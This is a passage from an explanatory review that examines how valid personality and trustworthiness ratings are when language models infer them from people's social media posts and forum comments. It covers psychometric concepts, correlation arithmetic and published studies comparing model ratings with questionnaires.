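# How valid are the traits that AI models infer from people's old online writing?

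## What it takes for a trait inference to be valid

Personality inference from text means estimating what people are like from what they have written. Researchers have used computers to count psychologically telling words since the 1960s, and in the 2010s they began training statistical models on social media posts. Now anyone can paste years of someone's comments into a large language model, ask whether the writer is conscientious, anxious or trustworthy, and get a fluent answer within minutes. Finding out whether that answer is true is a measurement problem that psychologists have worked on for about a century.

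*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (December 2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade old comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, along with the comments under them. He then had the model work out what had happened since and give individual commenters letter grades for how well they had predicted it. Grading the month took 930 queries and roughly an hour, and cost about $58. He warned that people behave online as though obscurity protected them, and advised them to "be good" because everything they write today may come under close scrutiny once AI is cheap enough.

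The model graded commenters' foresight about technology and business, and some of the grades rest on very little evidence. In the ranking, *Hall of Fame*, the top account has 25 grades and the account in sixth place has three. (The formula evidently pulls short records toward the middle, since that account's two A+ grades and one A average to an A-, but it still ranks sixth.) One commenter got a C for a thread in which, according to the model's own note, the person had made no visible prediction. Karpathy did not check the grades against any measure of the people, such as a questionnaire or an independent forecasting record. The project therefore shows that a model can now judge strangers by their ten-year-old comments for little money, but it does not establish whether those judgments are valid.

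Three months later, *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments* (Willison, 2026) moved from grading forecasts to describing people. The software developer Simon Willison gave a model a user's last 1,000 comments and told it to "profile this user". His own profile described him as energetic, combative when challenged and generally good-natured, and he judged all of it accurate. This is a weak test because the model had worked out his name and could draw on whatever else it had learned about him, a well-known blogger. The subject of a profile also cannot easily tell whether the same description would fit many other people. Willison mainly uses the profiles to avoid long arguments with people who have a history of arguing in bad faith, so he is acting on a small judgment of their trustworthiness.

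### Traits and footprints

A trait is a lasting tendency, which varies between people, to think, feel and act in a certain way. One angry comment is a piece of behaviour, and it takes anger across many situations to establish the trait of irritability. The standard set of broad traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised and persistent), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood).

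The Big Five personality traits came out of language. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had people in the 1930s say whether adjectives such as "friendly" described someone, then grouped the adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. To his surprise, five groups were enough. Over the next two decades, other psychologists extended the work to thousands of words, which led to the modern five traits. Trustworthiness, the tendency to keep commitments and not exploit others, is not one of the five, but researchers can measure it by conduct, such as whether people repay loans.

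Traits are usually measured by self-report, in which people fill in a questionnaire about themselves and their answers add up to a score. A digital footprint is the record a person leaves online, such as posts, comments and Likes. *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) describes the field's underlying assumption that personality shapes how people act online, so their digital footprints should reveal something about their personality.

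### From text to score

There are two main ways to turn a person's posts into a trait score. The older one trains a model on posts and questionnaire scores from the same users. Researchers build a table with a row for each user and a column for each word or phrase, and fill each cell with the number of times that user wrote it. Most cells are zero because most people never use most phrases, so the researchers compress the table into a manageable number of features. They then fit an equation that predicts the questionnaire score from those features. One well-known study that Bleidorn and Hopwood review started with 66,732 Facebook users and more than 50,000 language features, and kept 5,106 of the features for the final models.

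With so many features, some will match the questionnaire scores by chance. To guard against this, researchers split the users into, say, ten groups, fit the equation on nine, predict the scores of the tenth, and repeat for each group. Accuracy is then the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. This protects against flukes within one sample, but Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that it cannot establish that the equation works on another platform or population. It also cannot establish that the equation works on text from another decade, because what a given text indicates about its writer may change over time (construct drift).

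The trained route also keeps any feature that predicts a trait, whether or not the feature has anything to do with it. Early studies with small samples found a correlation of 0.18 between neuroticism and the number of letters in a person's last name, which is surely a fluke. Larger samples removed much of that noise but still left correlations that are hard to explain. For example, people who Liked "Hello Kitty" on Facebook tended to be more open, less conscientious, less agreeable and less emotionally stable. Bleidorn and Hopwood compare this with the first version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s whose makers picked items purely because they separated patients with different diagnoses. It predicted well, but its scales overlapped and their names were so misleading that clinicians began calling them by number, problems that later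 versions had to fix.

In zero-shot inference, a newer method, a language model rates a person from text without training on examples of scored people. The user writes a prompt that defines the trait, pastes in the text and asks for a rating. Low and colleagues illustrate this with a short message from someone who feels alone, says nobody cares and finds therapy useless. The prompt defines loneliness and several other constructs, and asks for a score from 0 to 1 for each, plus the words that support it. In the illustration, the model returns 0.84 for loneliness and lists two phrases as evidence. A word list would have matched only "alone" and missed the sentence about nobody caring. Low and colleagues caution that a model's explanation, such as these phrases, can be plausible without reflecting how the model arrived at its answer.

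Rating a person's traits takes more than classifying what they wrote. A careful human reader can tell whether a message expresses loneliness, but whether its writer is a lonely person depends on years of life that mostly happened offline. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as psychological instruments, cites a comparison across 15 datasets in 12 languages in which GPT-4 classified text about as accurately as models with special training. That is good evidence of reading skill, but it supports trait inferences only to the extent that the text reflects the writer's traits.

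Nobody has tied the scale of a zero-shot score to a population either, whereas an equation fitted to questionnaires predicts a person's position among the people who took them. When a language model gives a stranger 4 out of 5 for conscientiousness, the 4 has no fixed meaning until someone runs the same prompt on many people and sees where they fall. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, and concluded that language models cannot yet replace established tests where the stakes are high. Much of the work they reviewed used GPT-4 or older models, so the dependence may be smaller with current ones.

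### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose a model reads the posts of a forum user, Dana, and rates her 4.2 out of 5 for conscientiousness, well above the forum's average.

The 4.2 first has to be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement under the same conditions gives a similar answer. If a second run on the same posts gives 2.9, the score is of little use. Rerunning the model is a very lenient test, though, because it only detects randomness in the model. A better test is to split each user's posts randomly into two halves, score the halves separately and correlate the results across a few hundred users. Another is to reword the prompt. By these standards, the position of an account with three grades in Karpathy's ranking would be unreliable, since a single different thread could change it a lot.

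Dana's score could pass all of these tests, staying close to 4.2 for each half of her posts and each wording of the prompt, and still be wrong. The model's ratings might mostly follow spelling and punctuation, and Dana might be a copy editor who punctuates well but pays her bills late and misses deadlines. Because all her posts are cleanly written, more runs or more posts would only repeat the error, and detecting it would take information from outside the text.

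One source of outside information is another accepted measure of the same trait. Convergent validity is how closely a score agrees with that measure. To estimate it, a researcher would give Dana and several hundred other users a conscientiousness questionnaire and correlate the answers with the model's ratings. If copy editors are rare and neat writers tend to be organised, the correlation will be positive even though the model rated Dana wrongly.

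Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters, such as job performance or loan repayment. To test it here, the researcher would check whether users with high ratings do better work. Low and colleagues also count agreement with an established questionnaire as criterion validity. They distinguish prospective validity, where the score comes before the outcome, from cases where both are measured at the same time. A lender who reads posts from 2016 to judge a borrower in 2026 relies on prospective validity over a ten-year gap.

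Trait ratings can agree well with a questionnaire (convergent validity) and still predict outcomes poorly (criterion validity). *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) reports that, across many studies, questionnaire scores for conscientiousness correlate about 0.25 with job performance. If a model's ratings correlate 0.3 with the questionnaire, and carry no information about job performance beyond what the questionnaire captures, their expected correlation with performance is 0.3 times 0.25, or 0.075, which is close to zero. Posts may well contain information that the questionnaire misses, but showing this requires comparing the ratings with performance directly.

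Low and colleagues complain that such checks are rare. Most studies of text models report only how well the model reproduces human-assigned labels. Psychologists would not readily accept a questionnaire on that evidence alone, and Low and colleagues call the difference a double standard.

Random error lowers all of these correlations, because a noisy questionnaire and a noisy model rating agree less than the underlying quantities do. Researchers therefore often report a disattenuated correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be if the measures had no random error. The formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the ratings on Dana's forum correlate 0.30 with the questionnaire, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the questionnaire 0.90, the disattenuated correlation is 0.30 / √(0.70 × 0.90), or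 about 0.38.

The 0.38 is a fair estimate of how strongly the thing in the posts relates to the trait, which is what a theorist wants to know. It overstates how accurately anyone can judge Dana from her actual rating, because that rating still contains noise. When the aim is to place a person on the trait, Mõttus allows correcting only for error in the measure being predicted, on the ground that the target is the true trait and not an imperfect test of it. In the example this gives 0.30 divided by the square root of 0.90, or 0.32. An impressive accuracy figure could be any of these numbers, so it is worth checking which one is reported.

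### Self-report as a yardstick

Nearly all of this research treats questionnaire scores as the truth. Bleidorn and Hopwood note that researchers mostly make this assumption implicitly, by tuning models to reproduce those scores. But people don't see themselves perfectly, and some don't answer candidly. They also judge themselves against those around them, so a tidy person in a very tidy family may report being average. Even two questionnaires for the same trait disagree somewhat. Mõttus puts the typical correlation between different neuroticism scales at about 0.70, compared with close to 0.90 for a good test taken twice within two weeks.

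Ratings by friends or relatives help because they add an outside view. Friends see whether someone turns up on time and have less reason to flatter, but they miss a good deal, especially private worry. When people who know someone well fill in the same questionnaire about that person, their scores correlate at about 0.50 with the self-report, which Mõttus describes as unusually high for psychology.

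Friends' ratings are also useful for checking traits inferred from text because people shape the impression they give in both public posts and questionnaires. Someone who likes to appear organised will do so in both, so the model's rating will agree with the self-report partly because both reflect the same embellishment. That embellishment is less likely to explain agreement between the model's rating and a friend's.

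Some studies have compared how closely models and friends match people's self-reports. Bleidorn and Hopwood object that researchers had optimised the models to match those self-reports, whereas the friends were describing someone they knew. A model can therefore match self-reports more closely than a friend does without being a better judge of the person's traits.

### What a correlation means for one person

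Correlations describe groups, and most people greatly overestimate how well they predict an individual's traits. One way to make a correlation concrete is to calculate how often its predictions would place a person on the correct side of the median, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

For two normally distributed quantities with correlation r, Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the probability that both fall below their medians as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result that goes back to the nineteenth century. By symmetry the probability that both fall above is the same. Adding the two gives the chance of a correct placement:

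1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A text score that correlates 0.3 with conscientiousness puts about 60% of people in the correct half, above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing. The share is about 56% at a correlation of 0.2 and about 67% at 0.5.

Estimates of one person's trait also have large errors unless the correlation is very high. *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) compares the range within which a person's true value probably lies before and after one learns the predictor. At a correlation of r, the range narrows by 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 2% at r = 0.2, about 5% at 0.3 and 13% at 0.5. Halving the range requires a correlation of 0.87.

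Suppose Dana's conscientiousness is measured on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. About 95% of people score between 30 and 70, and without other information, we can only assume the same range for her. If her text score is one standard deviation above average, and such scores correlate 0.3 with the trait, the best guess for her rises to 53 and the 95% range becomes roughly 34 to 72. She could therefore still be among the most disorganised people on the forum or among the most diligent.

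The table lists these conversions alongside familiar relations from Mõttus's review. The third measure, which is also his, is how often a person falls in the same third of the population on both variables. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Correlation | A relation of about this size | Correct half | Same third | Range narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Parent's and child's score on a trait | 55% | 38% | 1% |
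| 0.25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 58% | 41% | 3% |
| 0.50 | Self-report and a friend's rating | 67% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.70 | Two questionnaires for one trait | 75% | 58% | 29% |
| 0.90 | The same good test two weeks apart | 86% | 74% | 56% |

These are averages over everyone, and the gains are uneven. In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld divided both variables into tenths and found that raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly improves the odds of placing the middle 80% of people in the right tenth, and that almost all the improvement is at the extremes. Mõttus found the same pattern with thirds. At a correlation of 0.25, someone with a medium score on one variable has a 34% chance of a medium score on the other, one percentage point better than guessing. Even among people high in X, more than half are also high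 in Y only once the correlation passes 0.40.

A stricter cutoff does not solve the problem. Mõttus gives the example of an employer who wants workers from the top quarter of performers and has a conscientiousness score that correlates 0.25 with performance. If the employer takes only applicants in the top 5% on the score, 43.5% of them will be top-quarter performers, compared with 25% of applicants picked at random. Most of those hired will still fall short of the target, and the employer will have rejected more than nine in ten of the top-quarter performers who applied.

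The employer may still benefit from using the score, because raising the share of strong performers from 25% to 43.5% is worth money over many hires, whichever applicants the score got wrong. But a wrong score matters a great deal to an applicant who is rejected because of it. The correlation can be strong enough to justify a hiring policy without being strong enough to justify a statement about Dana.

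Inferred traits are safer still to use for group averages, because random errors cancel out. Mõttus estimates that conscientiousness and general health correlate at only 0.05. In his example, which assumes the link is causal, a programme that moved 100,000 people from low to medium conscientiousness could take nearly 2,000 of them out of the low-health group, although nobody could say which ones. Averaging helps text-based scores too. When a model predicts conscientiousness on the 50-point scale at r = 0.3, the typical error is about 9.5 points for one forum user but, if the errors are independent, only about 0.1 points for the average of 10,000 users. But if the model gives lower scores for grammar mistakes and the 10,000 are writing in their second language, the average will be very precise and too low.

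## Comparing scores from social media posts with questionnaires

Much of what researchers know about how well scores from posts match questionnaires comes from one Facebook app, myPersonality. Between 2007 and 2012, it let people take a Big Five questionnaire, see their results and donate their profile data to research. About 4.5 million people installed it. The users were young (the average age in the three samples described below is 23 to 26), and a little over 60% were women. They took the questionnaire within a few years of writing the posts, so the data can show how well posts match a self-report from roughly the same period, but not whether a post from 2010 still describes its writer today.

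### Likes and language before chatbots

Prominent early results came from Facebook Likes rather than writing. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed a table of 58,466 American users' Likes to 100 components and used regressions to predict the users' questionnaire scores. Their predictions correlated 0.43 with self-reported openness, 0.40 with extraversion, and about 0.30 or less with the other three traits.

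They pointed out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the openness questionnaire, and concluded that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score itself. This comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are, because the questionnaire was unreliable. It had 20 items for five traits, and a good test has a retest correlation of about 0.90. Even a perfect measure of openness would correlate only √0.50, or about 0.71, with such a questionnaire, and 0.43 is well below that.

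*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Facebook Likes correlated 0.56 with these self-reports, while ratings by Facebook friends correlated 0.49. Bleidorn and Hopwood's objection about models fitted to self-reports applies to this study.

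Results from text matter more here than results from Likes, because someone who has only a stranger's old comments has no Likes to work with. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) built the Facebook equation with 5,106 features described earlier and tested it on 4,824 users kept out of the training data. These users had written about 4,100 words each on average. The predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the trait, with an average of 0.38. The average was 0.41 for users who had taken the 100-item questionnaire and 0.34 for those who had taken the 20-item version, so part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire.

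Friends' ratings of these users correlated only 0.32 with the users' self-reports, a weaker correlation than in the Likes study. Park and colleagues attributed the low figure to a form with just two questions per trait. Whether a model is more accurate than a friend therefore depends a good deal on how many questions the friend answered.

Park and colleagues also looked at narrower traits within the Big Five, using 348 people who had taken a much longer questionnaire. The predicted conscientiousness score correlated 0.08 with cautiousness, a part of conscientiousness. The predicted neuroticism score correlated 0.10 with immoderation, a tendency to give in to cravings. A lender would probably care more about these two traits than about most other parts of the Big Five.

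Meta-analyses give similar figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues of several kinds of digital footprint. The correlations were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness, and the differences between traits were not statistically significant. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) cites two meta-analyses of written language alone, one of 23 studies with correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 and another of 26 studies with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. A new method for reading posts would need correlations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 to count as an advance in accuracy.

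### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook updates

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested whether a chatbot could infer personality traits from posts without training on users whose questionnaire scores were known. They drew 1,000 adults at random from the myPersonality users who had completed the 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. They used each person's latest 200 updates, which averaged 17 words each, or about 3,400 words per person.

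In a short prompt, Peters and Matz asked the model to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, consider how personality might show in what people post online, and return only the numbers. Models at the time could not process much text at once, so the researchers gave them 20 updates at a time and averaged the ten sets of ratings. They ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the results.

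GPT-3.5's ratings correlated 0.27 with self-reports on average and GPT-4's 0.31, or 0.29 for the two together. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.29 puts about 59% of people in the correct half. GPT-4's correlation was higher for all five traits, though none of the five differences was statistically significant on its own. Park and colleagues' trained equation reached 0.38 on users of the same app, so the chatbots achieved about three quarters of its correlation without any training data. That is impressive engineering and makes the method available to anyone, but the scores correlate less strongly with self-reports than those researchers could already produce in 2014.

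The three runs agreed closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.96 depending on the model and trait. Randomness in the models' answers therefore explains little of the gap between their ratings and the questionnaire scores.

Accuracy rose with the number of updates, but most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates, and 20 updates (about 340 words) were enough to reach a good part of that maximum. Conscientiousness levelled off earliest. If this holds elsewhere, reading ten years of someone's comments instead of one year's would not make the estimate much more accurate. But the procedure also prevented the model from detecting patterns that only show over a long period, such as a person repeatedly announcing projects and never mentioning finishing them. Current models can read the whole history at once, and Peters and Matz suggest that this could raise accuracy.

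Both models also rated users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. A correlation does not reveal these shifts because it only compares people with one another. Anyone who reads a single profile without a comparison group will therefore tend to think an ordinary person is unusually anxious and unreliable.

Peters and Matz also had ratings by a Facebook friend for 68 of the users. The friends' ratings correlated 0.30 on average with the self-reports, and the models' ratings correlated about 0.27 with the friends' ratings. Peters and Matz concluded that the models were about as accurate as human observers. A sample of 68 is too small to support this, since the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.07 to 0.50. The friends' ratings were also based on only ten questions.

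### Essays and posts on X

Piastra and Catellani tested a later model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, on two other collections of writing. One contained 2,347 essays by psychology students, who had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came into their heads. The other contained posts on X (then Twitter) by 294 people, most of whom had contributed 100 posts. They prompted the model to act as a social psychologist and score each trait between −0.5 and +0.5.

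The table gives the correlations with self-reports from their basic prompt next to the earlier results from text.

| Trait | Trained equation, Facebook (Park and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, Facebook (Peters and Matz) | GPT-4, Facebook (Peters and Matz) | GPT-4o, essays (Piastra and Catellani) | GPT-4o, X (Piastra and Catellani) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
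| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The essay results are close to the Facebook ones, but the results for X are much worse. Openness is the easiest trait to predict on Facebook, yet the model's openness ratings on X did not predict users' questionnaire scores. Part of the reason may again be the questionnaire, which had only ten items, two per trait. The sample is also small enough that any correlation within about 0.11 of zero could be chance. Still, someone who had read only the Facebook studies would have expected openness to be one of the more trustworthy scores on X.

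The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Piastra and Catellani had it rate its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. On the posts from X, its average confidence was 0.79 for openness, where the correlation was about zero, and 0.70 for neuroticism, where the correlation was 0.27. As they gave it fewer posts per person, the correlations fell towards zero for all traits, while its confidence fell somewhat but stayed fairly high. On the essays, the model was more confident in its high scores, which were if anything less accurate.

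A person who pastes in a handful of comments is likely to get a profile worded as confidently as one based on several hundred. Newer models' stated confidence may match their accuracy better, but to find out, researchers would need a test like Piastra and Catellani's, in which they shorten the text and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

### High percentages and weak correlations

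Many computer science studies report accuracy as a percentage. Some of these percentages look far better than a correlation of 0.3, even though ratings that carry no information could produce them.

Piastra and Catellani calculated a "numerical accuracy" by subtracting the typical size of the model's errors, as a share of the whole scale, from 100%. For openness on X, the accuracy was 76%, even though the correlation was slightly negative. The figure is high because most people's scores lie fairly close together, so almost any guess in that range is nearly right. The self-reported openness scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale of length 1, so giving every user the group's average, without reading the posts, would have had an accuracy of 85%. This method is more accurate than GPT-4o on all five traits in both collections.

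Sorting people into "high" and "low" creates a similar problem when the groups differ in size. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. In their Reddit data, 11,709 of the 14,221 texts came from people they had classed as low in conscientiousness. A program that labeled every text "low" would be right 82% of the time without identifying anyone high in conscientiousness.

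Di Cursi and colleagues therefore scored the two groups separately, using a measure called F1. For the "high" group, F1 combines the share of real high scorers whom the model identifies with the share of its "high" answers that are correct. Guessing by coin toss would score about 0.5 for both groups if they were equal in size. Of 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and dataset, only 13 reached 0.5 for both groups. Giving the models long descriptions of each trait made them answer "high" more often, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers concluded that off-the-shelf language models are not yet suitable for predicting personality from text.

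The test was hard, though. Four of the five models were very small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. To avoid refusals, the researchers used the simpler prompt to instruct those models to judge the content of the text and not the person, whereas a questionnaire measures the person. The median Reddit text was also only 25 words long, and a model that cannot tell whether someone is conscientious from 25 words might still be able to from 1,000 comments.

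When the dividing line is the median, the two groups are equal and a percentage can be turned back into a correlation. Solving the earlier formula for r gives

r = sin(π × (share correct − 1/2))

Among the results from before language models that Di Cursi and colleagues regard as credible, the best accuracies are mostly between 55% and 65%. These correspond to correlations of about 0.16 to 0.45, much the same range as in the studies that report correlations directly.

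The formula also helps identify implausibly high results. Panfilova and Turdakov list published accuracies for predicting the Big Five from social media that range from 65% to almost 94%. With a median split, an accuracy of 85% would mean a correlation of 0.89, about as high as when people take the same good questionnaire twice within two weeks. An accuracy of 94% would mean a correlation of 0.98. No questionnaire score is reliable enough for that, so an accuracy that high must come from groups of unequal size, a flaw in how the model was tested, or both.

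### The same authors in training and test data

A common flaw is putting posts by the same people in both the training data and the test data. Suppose Dana, the forum user from the earlier examples, has written 600 posts, many of them about restoring motorcycles in Leeds, and scored 80 out of 100 for conscientiousness on a questionnaire. A researcher shuffles all the posts on the forum and puts 80% of them in the training set. This includes about 480 of Dana's posts, each labelled 80, so the model learns to associate motorcycles and Leeds with that score. It then correctly predicts 80 for her remaining posts because it has learned to recognise her. It would also give an 80 to another motorcyclist from Leeds who joined the forum.

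In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 935,102 Reddit posts by 1,568 people who had reported their Big Five scores, nearly 600 posts per person. They turned each post into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and trained a neural network to predict the person's scores from it. They treated every post as an independent sample and split the data 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets. They don't mention keeping all of a person's posts in the same set.

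Given one post by a person above the median on a trait and one by a person below it, the network ranked the two people correctly 82% to 83% of the time. If trait and prediction are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7, from single posts that averaged 90 words. Park and colleagues got 0.38 from more than 4,000 words per person, and two different questionnaires for the same trait typically correlate about 0.70. One Reddit comment is unlikely to be as informative as a second questionnaire. It is more likely that the network recognised many of the writers by their subjects and style.

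A second result from the same study supports this conclusion. When Maharjan and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 133 coarser features, such as how often a post uses words about emotions or social life, the network had much less information for recognising who wrote a short post. It ranked pairs correctly only 63% to 66% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, similar to results from other studies.

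They also had GPT-4o rate the same posts zero-shot, and its squared error was 45% higher than their network's. This is weak evidence about which method infers personality better. GPT-4o was given no training posts by the people who wrote these posts, so it could not recognise them. Unlike the network, it also had no chance to learn which scores are typical on this scale. And its prompt described the input as a person's answers to five questions, but the input was a single Reddit post.

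Researchers should split the data by author, as Park and colleagues did, so that the model is tested only on people whose writing it wasn't trained on. Testing on new people also matters outside research, because an employer or lender will nearly always score people who were not in the training data.

### What the models pick up

Even a genuine correlation of 0.3 doesn't show which cues produced it. Peters and Matz say they do not know how their models arrived at the ratings. The ratings may reflect the trait itself or something that tends to go with it, such as a topic, a mood or the writer's age.

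Topics and mood clearly affect the predictions of trained models. Panfilova and Turdakov trained neural networks on 753,252 posts and reposts by 1,358 users of VK, the largest Russian social network, and then traced the predictions back to the inputs that influenced them most. The emotional tone of the posts, their subjects and the user's level of activity mattered for all five traits. The most influential subjects were crime and health shaming for conscientiousness, and drugs for neuroticism. If a court reporter reposted crime stories for work, her job would shift her conscientiousness score.

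Mood could also explain a finding by Park and colleagues. On questionnaires, scores for different traits correlated 0.19 with one another on average (ignoring the sign), but the scores predicted from language correlated 0.29. This would happen if the equation partly measured how pleasant a person's posts are, since pleasant posts would raise the predicted scores for agreeableness and extraversion and lower the one for neuroticism. Kosinski and colleagues, whose predictions of life satisfaction from Likes correlated only 0.17 with questionnaire scores, suspect that the questionnaire scores change with people's moods, while Likes build up over a longer period.

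Age and sex are stronger alternative explanations, because digital footprints reveal them so well. In the study by Kosinski and colleagues, predictions based on Likes correlated 0.75 with age and distinguished a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 93% of the time. Age and sex are also related to personality. The group differences that Peters and Matz report imply that being in the older half of their sample correlated about 0.22 with self-reported conscientiousness, and being a woman about 0.20 with self-reported neuroticism. GPT-4's ratings of these traits correlated 0.26 and 0.29 with the self-reports. A model that only guessed people's age and sex could come fairly close to those correlations.

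GPT-4 does not seem to have worked this way for neuroticism, because it gave women and men similar scores even though the women reported more neuroticism. The evidence is less clear for conscientiousness. When Peters and Matz rescaled the models' ratings to compare each user only with people of a similar age, the correlations with self-reports did not change significantly. Rescaling by sex gave the same result. But GPT-4 rated older users as considerably more conscientious, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that removing this difference would lower its correlation from 0.26 to about 0.2. A study with a sample of 1,000 could easily miss a drop of that size. So age probably accounts for some of GPT-4's apparent skill at judging conscientiousness, but not most of it.

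The ratings may also partly reflect social position. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) found that Likes and status updates predicted the income of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43. Openness, the best-predicted trait, had the same correlation in Kosinski and colleagues' study of Likes and across all of Park and colleagues' test users. If a model rates people as more conscientious partly because their writing resembles that of well-off people, its ratings will still correlate with questionnaires wherever income and conscientiousness are correlated. A lender who used such ratings would be turning down applicants partly for being poor, while believing that it had measured their character.

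The cues matter most when a score is used outside the setting where it was tested. Worry is probably part of neuroticism on any platform, but posts about drugs may mean one thing on VK and another on a forum for pharmacists. If the meaning differs, a model that relies on topics will fail even if it processes the text as accurately as before.

### Posts as a performance

Another objection is that posts show how people want to appear, so even a model that described this image accurately would reveal little about what they are actually like.

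Wu and Zheng (2019) studied 123 Chinese students in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* Each student provided screenshots of their last 20 updates on the social networks WeChat and QQ and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. A week later, 120 of them filled it in twice more, once for how they wanted to come across in their updates and once for how they thought they did. The researchers removed names, pictures and comments, then had 14 to 16 strangers rate each student's personality from the updates.

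The students wanted to seem more open, and especially more conscientious, than they thought they were. On average, they rated their own conscientiousness at 29.9 points on the questionnaire's scale and wanted their updates to convey 36.6.

A single stranger's ratings correlated between 0.07 and 0.15 with the students' self-reports, depending on the trait, and the average of all the strangers' ratings correlated between 0.17 and 0.27. Wu and Zheng call these judgments quite accurate. They are better than chance, but a correlation of 0.15 puts only 55% of people on the correct side of the median. The correlations for the averaged ratings are close to GPT-4's for Facebook users, although GPT-4 had ten times as many updates to read and the two groups of users differed in many ways.

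These results rule out the strong version of the objection, that posts are pure performance, because such posts would not match the self-reports at all unless people performed the same way on the questionnaire. There is also some evidence that performing is difficult. Students who wanted to seem open tended to believe that they did (the two ratings correlated 0.74), but how open they thought they seemed was almost unrelated to how open readers thought they were.

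Exaggeration in posts lowers the correlation with the questionnaire only when some people exaggerate more than others. If everyone exaggerated their conscientiousness by the same amount, the order of people would stay the same and the correlation would not change. It falls when disorganised people convincingly present themselves as organised and organised people don't bother to.

This seems most likely to have happened with conscientiousness. It had the largest gap between how students saw themselves and how they wished to appear, and readers also judged it least accurately. A single reader's ratings correlated 0.07 with the self-reports, and even the panel's average, at 0.17, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Data on five traits from one sample of students cannot prove that the gap made readers less accurate. They may have done badly because updates about a holiday or a song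 contain little evidence of whether someone meets deadlines.

Peters and Matz found something similar on Facebook. For conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. The friends' and models' ratings may have been more accurate than the users' own. But the friends had read the same updates that the models were given, so the same flattering or unflattering impression could have skewed both sets of ratings. Ratings from colleagues or relatives who never saw the updates would help separate these explanations.

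The audience probably matters as well. WeChat updates go to people who know the author and would notice a gross exaggeration. On Reddit or Hacker News, many people write under a pseudonym for strangers who cannot check their claims, which makes pretending easier but also gives them less reason to do it. Someone who is rude there may be showing a temper he hides from his colleagues, or he may be playing a part.

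## Comparing scores from interviews, diaries and chats with questionnaires

People choose what to post and for whom, and both choices can hide part of their personality. Researchers can avoid this by asking everyone the same question and keeping the answers private. If models rate people much more accurately from these answers than from posts, then much of the error in ratings based on posts comes from the posts themselves.

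### Why answers may reveal more than posts

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had participants record a one-minute video every day. The prompt told them to describe the day's most significant event, including what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Answers therefore cover behaviour, other people and emotions, which a post about a new phone may not mention at all. The researchers argue that such a loose prompt leads people to talk about the relationships and events that matter most to them, so even a short recording contains a lot of relevant material.

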